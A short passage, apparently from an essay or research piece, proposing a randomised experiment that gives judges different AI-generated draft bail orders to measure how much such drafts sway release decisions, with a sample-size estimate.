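To measure how much an AI-generated draft influences judges, researchers would need to give them the same case file with different drafts. One group could receive a draft order releasing the defendant, another a draft order detaining him, and a third no draft. The difference in release rates between the first two groups would measure this influence, and comparing each with the third would show which draft changed decisions. Some drafts should contain a deliberate error, such as an invented precedent, because following a sound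 draft may be sensible.

The Pakistan trial could not answer this question because it randomised access to the assistant, not what the assistant wrote. An experiment that randomised the drafts could be much smaller. With one borderline case per judge, about 350 judges split between the two drafts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference in release rates. Skeem and colleagues recruited almost that many judges for their sentencing experiment.
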